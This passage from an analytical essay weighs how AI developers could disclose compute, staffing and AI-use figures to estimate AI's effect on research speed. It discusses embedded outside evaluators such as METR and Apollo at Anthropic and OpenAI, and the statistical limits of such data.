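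Publishing ranges loses more information than one might expect, though it sounds safer than publishing exact figures. Suppose a developer reports compute in bands whose upper limit is 25% above the lower one. A reported tripling could then be anything from 2.4-fold to 3.75-fold growth, and the residual in the invented example would be between 1.5× and 1.9×, even if everything else were known. That range is only slightly narrower than the 1.4–2.0× that outsiders could get from existing compute estimates.

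Rivals could also use quarterly figures to anticipate a launch, because a jump in compute for final runs suggests that a large model is coming. Publishing the figures a year late would remove most of this risk. The data would then arrive too late for anyone to use them as a warning of a sudden speedup, but researchers could still use them to estimate r and test earlier claims.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some metrics confidentially and perhaps publish industry totals. Totals would hide each company's figures, but they would also hide the differences between companies that researchers need. If one developer's compute quadruples and another's doubles, their combined compute might triple, and outsiders couldn't check whether efficiency grew faster at the company whose compute quadrupled.

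Securities law gives listed companies another reason for caution. US rules restrict sharing important information with selected investors or analysts before the public has it, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic could publish the table with its quarterly accounts, so everyone gets it at once, and explain how it estimated the less certain rows. Outsiders who saw the figures earlier would have to keep them confidential and not trade on them.

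Cost is a weaker objection to disclosing current data, since developers probably already keep most of the records. Chan and colleagues call separating compute from labor costs "straightforward accounting". Sorting past computing jobs into experiments and final runs would take more work, which is a good reason to accept rough figures for 2023 and 2024.

### Could embedded evaluators collect the data?

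If developers won't publish the table, embedded evaluators (independent reviewers with access similar to an employee's) might be able to fill it in. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

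METR is the most obvious candidate to collect data for attribution. It has already estimated how much faster Anthropic's capabilities are advancing, and it has shown it will reject weak evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Chip-hours and headcounts wouldn't reveal model architecture, which remains off limits. It is less certain that Anthropic would let METR publish these figures, given how much it redacted from METR's November investigation.

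UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because banks can't choose their regulators. Other evaluators have less access than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, conducts narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them.

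OpenAI's program is more limited. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, and the terms fall short of the promised employee-level access. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team could observe little more than one quarter in that time, so it would need older records to calculate a growth rate.

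One of Apollo's terms could help with attribution. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. A similar rule for compute figures would at least show outsiders which figures the company refused to attest to.

METR has agreements with both companies, so it could apply the same definitions at each. But the developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion in October would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the measure applied to individual evaluators, METR would need separate teams and strict instructions for classifying each kind of job.

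Financial auditors could check other parts of the table. They know how to compare prices with invoices and staff numbers with payroll records, though they would need help to tell an experiment from a final run. No new US rule requires such checks. The White House accord of September 29 encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, but it is voluntary and leaves companies considerable control over what outsiders examine.

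Evaluators' independence is also a problem. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

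Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk. CNBC reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, citing its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees may now hesitate to explain to an evaluator what an entry in the compute records means.

### What exact figures would leave open

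If six developers published the whole table from the start of 2023 to the end of 2026, researchers would have 90 quarterly growth rates. These would provide far less evidence than 90 independent observations, because developers learn from one another's papers and products and buy similar chips at similar times, so their growth rates often rise together.

Researchers would also lack a comparison group. Every frontier developer uses AI in its research, so no one can observe how fast a developer would have progressed without it. Researchers could compare developers that use AI heavily with those that use it lightly, but a company might use more agents because it has better researchers or has just trained a better model.

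AI use would still rise together with compute and staff. Exact data would prevent a study from crediting AI with the effect of badly measured compute, but wouldn't make the two effects easy to separate. If growth in AI use and growth in compute have a correlation of 0.9, the estimate of AI's effect is about as precise as it would be with a fifth as many uncorrelated observations:

> 90 × (1 − 0.9²) = 17

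Even those 17 may be too many, because agents did very little work in the early quarters.

AI's effect could also change abruptly. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which AI does nearly all research tasks but progress still depends on people to choose the research direction. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the share of work that AI does. A relationship estimated from earlier quarters would then no longer hold, even if the figures were accurate.

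Developers could also add to the table the date on which each research team gained access to each new internal model. This would be easy to record and would help a little. If some teams got a model weeks before others for reasons unrelated to their work, such as the order of their security reviews, researchers could compare the teams' progress during the gap. They would learn how much the model helped those teams over a few weeks, but would still have to work out how much that help contributed to the next model.
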